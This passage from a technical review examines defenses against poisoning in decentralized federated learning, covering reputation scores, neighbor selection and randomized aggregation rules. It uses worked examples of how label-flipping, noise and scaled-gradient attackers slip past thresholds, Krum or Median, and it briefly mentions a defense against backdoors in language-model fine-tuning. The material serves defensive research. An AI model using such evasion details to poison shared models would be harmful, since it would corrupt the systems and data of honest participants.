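Zeng's code leaves the node's own model out of the similarity list, where its score would always be 1, but includes its loss in the list of losses. Including the loss helps when all of the node's neighbors are malicious. If the node's own loss is 0.40 and its two neighbors have losses of 2.10 and 2.15, the threshold is 1.25 and both neighbors fail. Without the node's own loss, the other two would form a single group and both neighbors would pass.

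But with non-IID data, a node's own model often fits its data much better than any other model. Suppose its own model has a loss of 0.20 and the models from four honest neighbors have losses of 0.45, 0.50, 0.52 and 0.55. The node's own loss forms one group and the neighbors' losses form another. The threshold is 0.325, so every neighbor's model fails.

Feng and colleagues present DBSCAN as a way to avoid choosing a threshold in advance, which requires knowledge that a designer rarely has, but choosing eps requires similar knowledge. Their eps of 0.1 determines how much honest models may differ before the node treats the difference as a sign of an attack. The code uses the same value for similarity scores, which run from 0 to 1, and for losses, which have no upper limit. A loss gap of 0.1 may be large for a well-trained digit model but small for a model trained on color photographs, whose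 losses are usually higher and more spread out.

### Do honest models form a single group?

The method relies on Feng and colleagues' explicit premise that, even with non-IID data, honest models typically cluster together while malicious ones deviate enough to form separate clusters. Their own test with two honest models and a label-flipping one gives reason to doubt this. If we treat each model as a single layer and assume equal lengths, Zeng's formula converts the test's cosine similarities for IID data into scores of 0.65 for the other honest model and 0.50 for the malicious one. The gap is above 0.1, so the node would detect the attack. With non-IID data, the scores are 0.55 and 0.52, which form one group, so similarity alone would miss the attacker and detection would depend on the loss.

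How often the premise fails in the other direction, by splitting honest models into several groups, depends on how far apart their scores are. For a rough idea, suppose that all nodes are honest and that their losses fall at random within a certain range, with every value equally likely. A node in a fully connected network of ten then has ten losses to compare, including its own, and a node in a ring has three. The probability that at least one gap exceeds 0.1 is:

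| Range of honest losses | False trigger, ring (3 losses) | False trigger, fully connected (10 losses) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 25% | 1% |
| 0.3 | 56% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 81% | 76% |
| 1.0 | 95% | over 99% |

These figures apply to one node in one round and ignore the similarity scores, which can also cause a false trigger. A small range is safe only if there are many scores to fill the gaps between the lowest and highest. A range of 0.5 is not extreme for non-IID data. By the earlier calculation for 8s, it could arise if one honest model does well on all of a node's classes and another fails on a class that makes up 10 percent of the node's images.

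The published experiments do not show how often false triggers happen. Zeng ran 1,020 experiments, but the defense was off in all 108 that had no attacker. The attack-free results in the 2024 paper also cover only the four ordinary aggregation rules. Zeng suspects that honest nodes sometimes disconnect from each other, and suggests this may be why the proactive defense did slightly worse than no defense when one node in ten flipped labels.

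Some evidence also supports the premise. When one node in ten sent noise in a fully connected network, Feng and colleagues found a clear separation between the scores of honest and malicious models. This test is easy, because almost any honest model looks normal next to one full of noise. One of Zeng's runs with label flipping on MNIST gave a stronger result, with each honest node ending up connected to every other honest node and to no attackers. Repeated averaging makes honest models more alike, and their losses on an easy dataset such as MNIST become small, so false triggers should become rarer as training proceeds.

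On harder tasks, the opposite of this premise can be true. *FedGraph* (2026), which defends the fine-tuning of language models against backdoors, is based on the observation that honest updates are varied while malicious ones are highly consistent with each other. It connects two participants in a graph if their updates have a similarity above 0.8 and treats tightly connected participants as suspects. DBSCAN would handle such a case badly. For example, if three honest neighbors have similarity scores of 0.75, 0.60 and 0.45, and two malicious ones have 0.50 and 0.51, DBSCAN puts the four lowest scores in a single group. The threshold is then 0.675, so the node keeps one honest neighbor and rejects the other two along with the attackers.

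### Sentinel weights models by their loss

Sentinel uses the same two kinds of evidence as the 2024 framework but combines them differently. Feng, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues, in *Sentinel* (2024), describe three steps:

1. The node computes the cosine similarity of each received model to its own, averaged over layers, and discards models below a fixed threshold.
2. It measures the loss of the remaining models on a small sample of its validation data and averages each neighbor's losses over all rounds so far. It then converts this average into a weight.
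3. It scales down any layer that is longer than the corresponding layer of its own model, which limits attacks that amplify a backdoor.

If $\bar\ell_i$ is the node's own average loss and $\bar\ell_j$ that of neighbor $j$, the weight is

$$v_j = \exp\left( - \frac{\max(\bar\ell_j - \bar\ell_i,\, 0)}{\bar\ell_i} \right).$$

A neighbor that does at least as well as the node gets a weight of 1, and the node sets very small weights to zero. Because the formula divides by the node's own loss, Sentinel becomes stricter as training lowers that loss. A neighbor whose loss is 0.1 higher gets a weight of 0.78 when the node's own loss is 0.4, but only 0.37 when the node's own loss is 0.1.

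The two examples from the last section but one show how this differs from a threshold. The node's own loss is 0.40 in both, and for simplicity there are no earlier rounds:

| Example | Received model's loss | DBSCAN threshold | Sentinel's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two attackers | 0.42 | passes | 0.95 |
| | 0.45 | passes | 0.88 |
| | 0.50 | passes | 0.78 |
| | 2.10 | fails | 0.01 |
| | 2.15 | fails | 0.01 |
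| No attackers | 0.55 | passes | 0.69 |
| | 0.75 | fails | 0.42 |

Both methods deal with the attackers, but Sentinel still gives some weight to the honest model with a loss of 0.75. Sentinel's weakness is that it averages losses over rounds. If an attacker's models have a loss of 0.45 for nine rounds and then 2.10 in the tenth, the attacker's average loss is only 0.615 and its weight is still 0.58. The 2024 framework would react at once because it uses only the current round's loss.

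Sentinel's developers also tested it without an attacker, in a fully connected network of ten nodes. With IID data, its F1-score was within about 0.02 of plain averaging on all five datasets. With α = 0.5, the results were:

| Dataset | FedAvg | Sentinel | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.941 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.836 | 0.727 | 0.770 |
| CIFAR10 | 0.599 | 0.448 | 0.459 |
| Sentiment140 (short messages) | 0.660 | 0.666 | 0.573 |
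| Purchase (shopping records) | 0.653 | 0.652 | 0.636 |

On the three image datasets, using the score lowered honest nodes' performance by 0.05 to 0.15 when there was no attack. The *Sentinel* paper attributes such losses to both tests. The similarity filter can discard honest models trained on unusual data, and the loss test gives a low weight to nodes whose data represent a minority. The paper suggests thresholds that adapt to the differences between nodes, which DBSCAN later provided in the 2024 framework.

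FLTrust, the other defense in the table, was designed for a server that has its own small, clean dataset. The server trains on this dataset and trusts participants whose updates point in a similar direction to its own. *FoggyTrust* (2026) notes that the trust scores become unreliable if the server's data do not represent those of the participants. In DFL, a node has to use its own data instead, and these are unrepresentative by definition when the data are non-IID.

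### History, opinions and uncertainty

Later systems collect more evidence to improve the score. *RepuNet* (Marroqui Penalva, Martínez Beltrán and colleagues, 2025) combines four measures of a neighbor's behavior: the similarity of its model, the fraction of parameters it has changed, how late its model arrives, and how many messages it sends. The similarity measure is a weighted average of four formulas, including cosine similarity and Euclidean distance. RepuNet does not test models on the node's own data.

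For each neighbor, the node compares the four measures with their past averages and gives the most weight to the one that has changed most. If similarity has changed by 0.3 and the other three measures by 0.1 in total, similarity gets 75 percent of the weight in the new score. The node then combines this score with the neighbor's earlier ones to get its reputation. A neighbor with a low reputation has less influence, or none, when the node averages the models, but it can recover by sending models that score well.

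Comparing a neighbor with its own past suits non-IID data, because an honest node with unusual data tends to send unusual models in every round. The method is less effective against a node that is malicious from the start, since its poisoned models become part of its record of normal behavior. RepuNet can also include feedback from other neighbors, which gives a node more information but lets attackers send false reports about honest nodes.

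A relative score can also penalize honest nodes. In *SwarmShield* (Justine, Manamohan and colleagues, 2026), an elected leader groups the participants' parameters into clusters and measures each participant's distance from the center of the main cluster. *SwarmShield* divides this distance by the largest one in the round, so the most distant participant always gets the lowest possible score for that round, even if everyone is honest. Scores from earlier rounds soften the effect, and the leader excludes only participants whose trust is well below the average.

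The experiments provide little evidence of how well this defense works. They used three nodes, one of them malicious, and the attacks barely changed the undefended system's accuracy on CIFAR10, which stayed between 57 and 59 percent. With the defense, accuracy was about 71 percent under every attack but only 58 percent when there was no attack. Removing poison would not by itself make the system so much more accurate under attack than without one.

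Vaishnav, Rangwala and colleagues (2026) address the ambiguity in the loss more directly in *Trust-Aware Topology Learning for Dynamic Decentralized Federated Learning under Adversaries*. Their system builds on MURMURA, an earlier system in which a node runs a received model on its own data and looks at why the model is uncertain. The node reduces the model's weight if the model is uncertain because it has never seen such data, but not if the data is simply difficult.

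To tell these cases apart, the models output the amount of evidence for each class as well as the class they favor. The uncertainty due to limited training data is usually calculated as $K/(K+E)$, where $K$ is the number of classes and $E$ is the total evidence. For example, an image of a digit could be a 3 or an 8. A model trained on many of both might output 45 units of evidence for each, which gives an uncertainty of 10/(10+90), or 0.1, even though neither digit is favored. A model trained on hardly any 8s might output 5 units in total, for an uncertainty of 0.67. Both models could have a high loss on this image, but only the second lacks relevant training data. A node still needs the loss, because a model trained on flipped labels can be confident and wrong.

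Vaishnav and colleagues also change what the score is meant to measure. They point out that an honest, well-trained model can still harm a node whose data are very different, so the node should give it less weight whatever the sender's intentions. But if a node wants a model that works on everyone's data, this weighting removes the knowledge it lacks.

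## How does a node change its neighbors?

Once a node has scored the models it received, it can cut links to some neighbors and look for others. The Zurich group built this into two defenses. In Voyager (2023), a node looks for more neighbors after a sign of attack, and in the 2024 framework it both drops and adds them.

### Voyager's three stages

Voyager runs on each honest node after the exchange of models. Feng and colleagues divide it into three stages:

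1. The anomaly detector computes the cosine similarity of each received model to the node's own, layer by layer. A model that is too dissimilar triggers the other two stages.
2. The topology explorer starts with a list of the node's current neighbors and adds the neighbors of those neighbors, and so on, until the list reaches a target length. It accepts only nodes with a high enough reputation, which is also a cosine similarity.
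3. The connection deployer sets up links to the new nodes. The node exchanges models and reputation scores with them and aggregates with Krum.

The trigger threshold is fixed for each dataset. To choose it, Feng and colleagues measured the similarity of honest models to each other and to poisoned ones:

| | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two honest models | 0.698 | 0.704 | 0.813 |
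| Honest model and one trained on flipped labels | 0.438 | 0.306 | 0.690 |
| Honest model and one with added noise | 0.049 | 0.059 | 0.440 |
| Chosen threshold | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

(As printed, the algorithm sounds the alarm when similarity is above the threshold. This must be a slip, since honest models would then trigger the defense and noisy ones would not.)

On CIFAR10, the threshold is only 0.01 above the similarity of a label-flipping model. All these measurements used IID data. In the group's later non-IID test on MNIST, even the malicious model had a similarity of 0.54, above the threshold of 0.5, so Voyager would probably have missed it.

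The target length of the neighbor list comes from Krum's tolerance. If $M$ is the expected number of malicious nodes among the original neighbors, the target is

$$\kappa_n = 2M + 2 ,$$

the length at which $M$ attackers are just within the limit that Feng and colleagues give for Krum. In a ring of ten nodes with three attackers, $M = 2 \cdot 3/9 = 0.67$, so a node needs 3.3 neighbors, or four after rounding up. To use this formula, a node has to know how many nodes are malicious. The formula also keeps $M$ constant as the list grows, which is correct only if every added neighbor is honest. With six attackers among ten nodes, the target is five neighbors, but each honest node has only three honest peers. The protection then depends on the reputation threshold, which has to stop the explorer from filling the list with attackers.

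The experiments used ten nodes in ring, star and random topologies, with up to six of them sending noisy models or flipping labels. Without an attack, Voyager did as well as the other methods. Krum and TrimmedMean resisted attacks somewhat when few nodes were malicious, but failed against noise when most were. Voyager had the best F1-scores under attack on all three datasets. Since it also aggregates with Krum, its advantage over plain Krum must come from the choice of neighbors.

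In a revised version of the paper, Feng and colleagues measured Voyager's overhead on CIFAR10 with two attackers. Starting from a ring, Voyager sent about 50 percent more data than Krum did in an unchanged ring, and much less than Krum did in a fully connected network. If traffic is proportional to the number of model transmissions, Voyager made about 30 transmissions per round instead of 20, or about three neighbors per node instead of two. Processor use hardly differed. Feng and colleagues left tests with non-IID data to future work.

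### The 2024 topology algorithm

The 2024 algorithm scores nodes by similarity and loss, and derives thresholds for both from the groups that DBSCAN finds. It first checks the nodes one at a time, dropping a current neighbor if either score is outside its threshold and adding a non-neighbor if both scores are within their thresholds. In proactive mode, it then adds the most similar remaining nodes if the neighbor list has become too short.

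The version that Feng and colleagues published differs from the code in Zeng's thesis in ways that affect the result:

| Step | Published algorithm | Zeng's code |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes it considers | Every node in the network | Every node whose model the node recorded that round |
| Drops a neighbor if | Similarity is too low or loss is above the threshold | The same, but a high loss counts only if it also exceeds the node's own loss |
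| Adds another node if | Similarity and loss are both within the thresholds | The same |
| Fills up the list by similarity | In proactive mode, whenever the list is too short | In proactive mode, only if the node has detected no attack |

The last difference can undo the defense. Suppose five of ten nodes are malicious, the minimum is six neighbors, and an honest node correctly drops all five attackers. It has four honest neighbors left. The published algorithm then adds the two most similar nodes that are not on its neighbor list, but the only candidates are the attackers the node has just dropped. Zeng's code avoids this, but it has no minimum after an alarm, so a node that rejects all its neighbors and finds no replacements trains alone.

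The code also makes it slightly easier to keep an existing link than to gain a new one. For example, suppose the loss threshold is 0.70 and the node's own loss is 0.90. A neighbor with a loss of 0.80 keeps its link because its loss is lower than the node's, but a non-neighbor with the same loss does not gain a link.

If only one of the two lists of scores splits into groups, the threshold for the other list stays at its permissive starting value, which is 0 for similarity and 10 for loss. A single suspicious gap in the losses is therefore enough for a node to cut a link, even if all the models are similar.

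### What each mode does when it finds no attack

If the similarity and loss values each form a single group, the node detects no sign of attack. A reactive node then keeps its neighbors, while a proactive node drops every neighbor whose model has a higher loss on the node's data than the node's own model.

Suppose that a node in a fully connected network of ten has a loss of 0.40, and that its nine neighbors have losses of 0.36, 0.38, 0.41, 0.43, 0.45, 0.47, 0.50, 0.52 and 0.55. All nine are honest. No gap exceeds 0.1, so in reactive mode the node keeps every link. In proactive mode, it drops the seven neighbors with losses above 0.40 and keeps two. Zeng's code sets the minimum for a fully connected network at 70 percent of the original list, which is six neighbors here. The node therefore takes back the four most similar of the seven and loses three honest neighbors.

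This outcome should be common with non-IID data, because a node's own model often fits its data best. The own-loss threshold then rejects almost all peers, and the fill-up step in effect chooses the neighbors. So in quiet rounds, proactive mode tends to connect each node to the peers whose models are most like its own.

Reactive mode keeps honest links in place when it detects no attack, but it also keeps attackers connected if their models don't form a separate group. It saves little computation, because a reactive node needs scores to detect an attack, so both modes score every recorded model in every round after the first exchange.

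### From ten connected nodes to a closed honest group

In Zeng's label-flipping run on MNIST, the ten nodes started with all 45 possible links. By round 10, the honest nodes were fully connected to each other and cut off from the attackers, which is what the algorithm is supposed to achieve.

For example, suppose three of ten fully connected nodes are attackers. Of the 45 links, 21 connect two honest nodes, 21 connect an honest node to an attacker, and 3 connect two attackers. In round 0, the nodes only share their starting parameters, so there is nothing to score. In round 1, each node trains and receives nine models. Suppose one honest node's model has a loss of 0.40, the six other honest models have losses between 0.42 and 0.55, and the attackers' models have losses between 2.10 and 2.20. The threshold is the midpoint of 0.55 and 2.10, about 1.33, so the node drops the three attackers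 before it aggregates.

If the other six honest nodes get the same result on their own data, all 21 links between honest nodes and attackers disappear within one round. This leaves the seven honest nodes fully connected to each other, with no path from an attacker to an honest model. The attackers' links to each other remain but are harmless.

If an honest node mistakenly keeps one attacker as a neighbor, the attacker can still influence other nodes through it. If the node averages eight models with equal weights, the attacker's share is 1/8. In the next round, the node passes its model to six others, each of which averages seven models, so the attacker's share there is 1/56, or just under 2 percent. This dilution limits the damage from a model trained on flipped labels, but not necessarily from one containing strong noise.

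The algorithm describes what each node does with its own list but doesn't specify what happens when two nodes disagree. Zeng writes that nodes "attempt" to connect, which suggests that the other node can refuse. An attacker has no reason to refuse, so it is always available as a new neighbor.

### Where do the other nodes' models come from?

To add a good neighbor, a node must score nodes that are not yet its neighbors, and it needs their models to do so. The published algorithm loops over all nodes as though every model were available. That is true in a fully connected network, at least in the first round, but a node in a ring receives only two models and cannot score the other seven nodes.

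Zeng's code scores only nodes whose models are recorded for the current round, and the thesis does not show how a non-neighbor's model would get into that record. If the record contained only neighbors' models, the instruction to add nodes would have no effect, and the neighbor list could only shrink. Every recorded node would then be a neighbor, so in proactive mode the code would treat each round's network as fully connected and apply the 70 percent rule again. The minimum could fall from nine neighbors to six, then four, two, one and none.

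Zeng's results suggest that each node's record covered more than its immediate neighbors. Under label flipping on MNIST, networks that started as a ring, a star or a fully connected network performed almost identically after about three rounds. Zeng attributes this to honest nodes connecting to each other. A ring node could not have found new honest neighbors by scoring only the two it started with, so the experiments probably gave nodes access to models from outside their neighborhood, either directly or through other nodes.

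Feng and colleagues state that their algorithms require no additional transmissions and therefore put no extra load on the network. This is right if it means that nodes exchange no reputation scores or other new kinds of message. The number of model transmissions is a different matter, as a count for ten nodes, three of them malicious, shows:

| Starting topology | No defense | Every node scores every other | Honest nodes exchange models only with each other |
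|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 90 | 90 | 42 |
| Ring | 20 | 90 | 42 |
| Star | 18 | 90 | 42 |

In a fully connected network, the claim holds, and traffic can even fall once honest nodes have cut off the attackers. In a ring, scoring every node takes 4.5 times as many transmissions as ordinary training. For the digit model, which has 235,000 parameters of four bytes each, that is about 85 megabytes per round instead of 19. Even without the scoring traffic, a ring that turns into a full network of seven honest nodes would have more than twice its original traffic. The gap widens as the network grows. With 100 nodes, ordinary training in a ring takes 200 transmissions per round, while having every node score every other node takes 9,900.

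Passing models from neighbor to neighbor would not solve the problem. Each node would still have to receive nine models, and the nodes in between could alter the models they forward unless the senders sign them. A model that travels one link per round would also arrive after its sender has trained further.

Voyager has a similar gap. Each node looks for candidates among its neighbors' neighbors, which keeps the search small. But the node needs a candidate's reputation score before adding it, and calculates that score only afterward. Nodes exchange reputation scores, so a neighbor could provide the first one, but a malicious neighbor could then recommend other attackers.

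To reduce communication, each node could request models from only a few candidates per round. In a ring of ten nodes, one request per node would add ten transmissions to the usual 20. Discovery would be slower, which matters in experiments that last only ten rounds. Some requests would also have to go to dropped neighbors, since a node can reconsider them only if it keeps receiving their models.

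### Lost links and slower learning

Voyager's designers warned that a filter in DFL can remove all of a node's neighbors and break the network into fragments. An honest node can lose links in two ways, by rejecting honest neighbors and by being rejected. Suppose that each of seven honest nodes wrongly rejects every other honest node with the same probability, independently, and that a link survives only if both sides accept it:

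| Chance of wrongly rejecting an honest node | Share of honest links that survive | Average honest neighbors, out of 6 | Chance that a given node loses all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 64% | 3.8 | 0.2% |
| 40% | 36% | 2.2 | 7% |

In practice, neighbors' mistakes are correlated, because a node with unusual data is likely to have a high loss or low similarity at all its neighbors. Complete isolation is therefore more common for such nodes than in the table, and rarer for the rest.

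Nodes that keep some of their links still learn more slowly from each other. *Towards Practical Overlay Networks for Decentralized Federated Learning* (2024), a paper on how to build the network of links, rates convergence as slow in a ring or grid and fast in a fully connected network. The averaging formula shows how large the difference is. With equal weights and no training, differences between nodes in a fully connected network disappear after one round. In a ring of ten, the most persistent pattern of differences shrinks each round only by the factor

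$$\frac{1 + 2\cos 36^\circ}{3} \approx 0.87 ,$$

so about 26 percent of it remains after ten rounds.

Slow mixing costs more when the data are non-IID, because a node then depends on distant nodes for classes it rarely sees. The attack-free results of Feng and colleagues with FedAvg show this. The table gives the amount by which the F1-score in a ring falls short of that in a fully connected network:

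| Dataset | α = 100 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.011 | 0.052 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.017 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR10 | 0.069 | 0.139 |

The penalty for a sparse network at least doubles on every dataset. Its exact size is uncertain, since Zeng reports a far larger gap on CIFAR10 without attacks. The F1-score there was 0.76 in the fully connected network and 0.20 in the ring, a loss Zeng attributes to information fading with every node it passes through. A defense that removes links from a network of honest nodes moves its performance toward the ring's, and does so in the non-IID setting, where links are most valuable.

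### Groups of similar nodes

The algorithm can also group honest nodes by the data they hold. Both scores favor a neighbor with similar data, because its model tends to have similar parameters and a low loss on the node's own images. In proactive mode, the fill-up step selects directly for similarity.

In an extreme case, four of seven honest nodes hold only the digits 0 to 4 and the other three hold only 5 to 9. A model from one group gives a very high loss on the other group's images, so the losses separate into two clusters and each group cuts off the other as if it were malicious. Every node then learns only from nodes with the same five digits, so no model can classify more than half of a balanced ten-digit test correctly, however long training lasts. The split also leaves each group with fewer honest nodes to counter attackers. If the network contains three attackers, the smaller group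 could face as many attackers as it has honest nodes.

At α = 0.5, nodes share many classes, so the separation should be much weaker, but a node could still lose the few neighbors with many examples of a class it lacks. Some methods for DFL without attackers instead have nodes seek out dissimilar neighbors, because a node can learn the most from them. This rule would be dangerous under attack, since a poisoned model can easily be the most dissimilar.

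Feng and colleagues argue that the preference for similar nodes reduces the effect of non-IID data, and they credit it with improving the models' performance as well as protecting them. This is plausible for a node that will use its model only on data like its own, but not for one that joined the network so that its model could handle cases missing from its own data.

### Every new neighbor sees the model

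A trained model contains traces of its training data. In a membership inference attack, someone with access to the model tries to determine whether a particular example, such as a certain patient's record, was part of that data. Attackers can also try to reconstruct examples from parameter updates. DFL makes access easy because a node sends its individual model to every neighbor in every round. The 2022 study *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning*, which introduced state override, concluded that any participant can mount such attacks and that removing the server brings no privacy advantage.

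Changing neighbors exposes a node's model to more nodes. In a fixed ring of ten nodes with three attackers placed at random, an honest node has a 42 percent chance of having no malicious neighbors, in which case its model never goes directly to an attacker. If all nodes score each other, all three attackers receive its model, because two nodes have to exchange models before either can judge whether the other would be a good neighbor.

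The 2024 defense by Feng and colleagues assumes that attackers know only their own surroundings, including the models their neighbors share. Sending every model to every node for scoring also weakens that assumption, because an attacker then sees models from the whole network, whatever the topology. The extra models help the attacker with both optimized poisoning and privacy attacks.

Ignoring an attacker's models protects a node's parameters from poisoning, but the attacker can still see those parameters until the node stops sending it models. Links can also reveal information about the nodes' data, because nodes with similar data are more likely to stay connected. For example, an observer who learns that two hospitals are neighbors has a hint that their patients are similar.

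Changing neighbors at random can improve privacy, even though more nodes see each model. *Exposing the Vulnerability of Decentralized Learning to Membership Inference Attacks* (2024) found that vulnerability to these attacks depends strongly on how well the network mixes models. Frequent exchange with varied partners leaves less of any one node's data recognizable in its model. The 2024 framework gets less of this benefit if it settles into a fixed group, and least if the nodes in that group have similar data.

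The usual privacy protections conflict with the reputation score. *Topology-Aware Privacy Amplification in Decentralized Learning* (Tomassen, 2026) combines two of them against membership inference: chunking, which divides a model into pieces, and differential privacy, which adds noise to limit what anyone can learn about a single example. A node that receives only a piece of a model cannot run it on held-out data to measure its loss. Noise makes an honest model less similar to its neighbors' models, as poisoning would. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum of several models, would hide the individual models the defense must inspect.

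## What does switching the aggregation rule add?

A node that changes its neighbors can still have attackers among them, because its scores miss some poisoned models. In the second strategy of the 2024 framework, the node randomly chooses from a small pool of rules for aggregating the models it holds, so an attacker who has tuned a model to pass one rule may face another.

### How a node switches

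In Feng and colleagues' algorithm, honest nodes draw their aggregation rule from a pool of Krum, Median and TrimmedMean. In proactive mode, a node draws a rule every round. In reactive mode, it draws one only after detecting a malicious node, and it also leaves that node's model out of the aggregation.

The code for this strategy comes from *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks in Decentralized Federated Learning through Moving Target Defense*, a Zurich master's thesis by Ye (2024). A node never draws the rule it is already using, so it always chooses between the other two. This guarantees a change, but it also lets an attacker who knows the current rule guess the next one half the time instead of a third of the time. The current rule may not be hard to find out. In a fully connected network, the attacker holds the same models as its victim, so it can apply all three rules itself and see which result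 is closest to the model the victim sends next.

In Ye's code, proactive mode does not exclude any nodes. Reactive mode starts only in the third training round, and its nodes use FedAvg until the first alarm, so they have no protection in the first two rounds.

Exclusion and switching partly do the same job. If a node has correctly excluded every attacker, a plain average is usually the best way to combine the remaining models. Switching is useful mainly against attackers that the reputation scores miss.

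### Does the pool include FedAvg?

Both Feng and colleagues and Ye list FedAvg as part of the pool in their text, but their algorithms leave it out. This matters because robust rules reduce performance when there is no attack. Feng and colleagues measured these F1-scores in a fully connected network at α = 0.5, without attackers:

| Fixed rule | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.919 | 0.818 | 0.584 |
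| TrimmedMean | 0.919 | 0.830 | 0.553 |
| Median | 0.910 | 0.803 | 0.552 |
| Krum | 0.847 | 0.759 | 0.457 |

Krum does worst on every dataset because it keeps only one model. On CIFAR10 it scores 0.127 below FedAvg, compared with 0.036 at α = 100. A node that draws equally from the three robust rules uses Krum in a third of all rounds, so switching lowers performance even when every node is honest, and the loss grows as the data become more uneven. Adding FedAvg to the pool would reduce this loss.

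Adding FedAvg to the pool would also weaken the defense considerably, because a single node that sends noise can ruin a plain average. If each node chose among four rules with equal probability every round, it would have a 94 percent chance of using FedAvg at least once in ten rounds. With nine honest nodes and one attacker, at least one honest node would use FedAvg in 92 percent of rounds and then send its damaged model to the others. The algorithm's three-rule pool is therefore safer, unless the node has already excluded the attackers.

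### From the maximum to the average

The theoretical case for switching comes from federated learning with a server. In *Understanding Byzantine Robustness in Federated Learning with A Black-box Server*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2024) compare a server whose aggregation rules the attackers know with one whose rules are secret. They assume that each rule has an attack designed to do it the most harm.

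Suppose there are two rules and two attacks, which do the following damage:

| | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Average of both rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Attack B | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

If the server always uses rule 1 and the attacker knows it, the attacker chooses A and does damage of 0.9. If the server always uses rule 2, the attacker chooses B and does 0.7. If the server instead picks between the rules with equal probability, the attacker has to choose its attack before the server draws a rule. Even if it knows both rules, the most damage it can do on average is 0.6, with A. If it doesn't know the rules and picks its attack at random, the average over the four combinations of attack and rule is 0.5.

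Let $\rho_{ij}$ be the damage that attack $i$ does to rule $j$. If the rule is fixed and known, the damage is $\max_i \rho_{ij}$, the most that any attack does to that rule. If the rule is drawn at random from a known pool, the damage is $\max_i \mathbb{E}_j[\rho_{ij}]$, the highest average that any one attack achieves. If the pool is hidden, the attacker also has to guess, and the damage becomes $\mathbb{E}_i\mathbb{E}_j[\rho_{ij}]$, which is never higher than that maximum. Zhao and colleagues describe this as secrecy lowering the damage from a maximum to an expectation.

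The hidden pool does not guarantee 0.5, because an attacker who happens to choose A still achieves 0.6. Attackers could also try different attacks and watch the results, which is why Zhao and colleagues advise against relying on a single secret rule.

Choosing between rules with unequal probabilities can make the defense less dependent on secrecy. If the server uses rule 1 a third of the time and rule 2 two thirds of the time, both attacks do average damage of 0.5, even if the attacker knows these probabilities. In game theory, such a randomized choice is called a mixed strategy. *Mixed Nash for Robust Federated Learning* (Xie, Pethick and colleagues, 2024) applies game theory to this problem with a defense called RobustTailor, which uses simulation to choose how to aggregate. Under strong attacks, RobustTailor performed almost as well as a server that knew which participants were honest.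 The Zurich framework does not weight its choice of rule in this way.

### How many rules have to withstand an attack?

Zhao and colleagues call a rule robust if its result meets two requirements. It must point in the same general direction as the average of the honest updates, and it must be close to that average. If $Q$ is the result, $V_i$ the update from participant $i$, $H$ the set of honest participants and $\bar V$ their average update, the second requirement is

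$$\lVert Q - \bar V \rVert^2 \le \rho \cdot \frac{1}{|H|} \sum_{i \in H} \lVert V_i - \bar V \rVert^2 .$$

The coefficient $\rho$ is the damage from the example. A lower $\rho$ means the result stays closer to the honest average, relative to how much honest updates differ.

Now suppose that an attack defeats some of the rules in the pool, so that their results push the model backward. Let $a$ be the strongest backward push from any defeated rule, $b$ the weakest forward push from any other rule, and $P$ the probability of drawing a rule that withstands the attack. The model still moves forward on average if $Pb$ is greater than $(1-P)a$, which gives Zhao and colleagues' condition:

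$$P > \frac{a}{a+b} .$$

With three equally likely rules, an attack that defeats one leaves $P = 2/3$, and the condition holds if $a$ is less than twice $b$. If the attack defeats two rules, $a$ must be less than half of $b$. If it defeats all three, $P$ is zero and the condition cannot hold.

The condition also shows why including FedAvg in the pool is dangerous. An attacker who knows the other updates can shift a plain average by any amount, so $a$ has no upper limit. No matter how rarely the server draws FedAvg, a large enough shift can outweigh all the rounds that use other rules.

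The pool also needs rules with different weaknesses. Median is TrimmedMean with as much trimmed as possible, so an attack on one is likely to harm the other, leaving only Krum to counteract it. The Zurich pool may therefore be closer to two rules than three, with Median or TrimmedMean in use two thirds of the time.

### The error that remains

Even if the condition holds, random switching does not remove the error caused by non-IID data. Zhao and colleagues prove a limit on the average squared length of the gradient during training, which would approach zero if training settled at an optimum. Most terms in the limit shrink as the number of rounds grows, but one does not:

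$$15\,\bar\rho\,G^2 .$$

Here $\bar\rho$ is the average coefficient over the random draw, and $G$ limits how far any honest participant's gradient can be from the overall gradient. In the two-rule example, switching lowers the worst case from 0.9 to 0.6, which reduces this term by a third. But the term grows with the square of $G$, so a 22 percent increase in $G$ cancels the improvement, and doubling $G$ quadruples the term.

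This is consistent with the lower bounds proved by Karimireddy and colleagues and by Allouah and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues' theorem also requires that fewer than half the participants in any round are malicious, so it does not cover the experiments with a PNR of 50 or 70 percent.

### Experiments with a server

*MixTailor* (Ramezani-Kebrya, Tabrizian and colleagues, 2022) is the earlier randomized scheme. In every iteration, the server draws one of 64 rules with equal probability. The pool contains 16 versions each of Krum, Median, the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all updates) and Bulyan (which selects updates and then trims them). The versions of each type differ in how they measure distance. The attackers may know the pool but not the draw. The scheme's theoretical condition is the same as Zhao and colleagues' for equal probabilities, except that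 it replaces $a$ with a cautious upper estimate.

The MixTailor experiments used twelve participants, two of them malicious. The attackers averaged the honest gradients, reversed the result and multiplied it by a factor. A factor of 0.1 defeats Krum, probably because the two malicious vectors are identical and very short, so they lie close to each other and not far from any honest gradient. Median is vulnerable to a factor of 10, which puts the malicious values beyond the honest ones on the wrong side. Drawing the aggregation rule at random can exploit this difference in weaknesses. On MNIST with IID data, MixTailor came within 1 percent of the accuracy reached by averaging only the honest gradients, whichever factor the attackers used.

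In a harder test, the attackers simulated the server in each iteration and picked the most damaging of four factors:

| Method | Accuracy on MNIST |
|---|---|
| Average of honest gradients only | 97.62–97.68% |
| MixTailor | 91.80–92.55% |
| Median | 85–87% |
| Krum | 83–85% |

This test favored MixTailor somewhat. Against Krum and Median, the attackers optimized for the rule that the server used. Against MixTailor, they drew a rule from the pool at random and optimized for that one, which saved computation. A stronger attacker would look for the factor that does the most damage on average across the pool, like the attacker who chooses A in the two-rule example.

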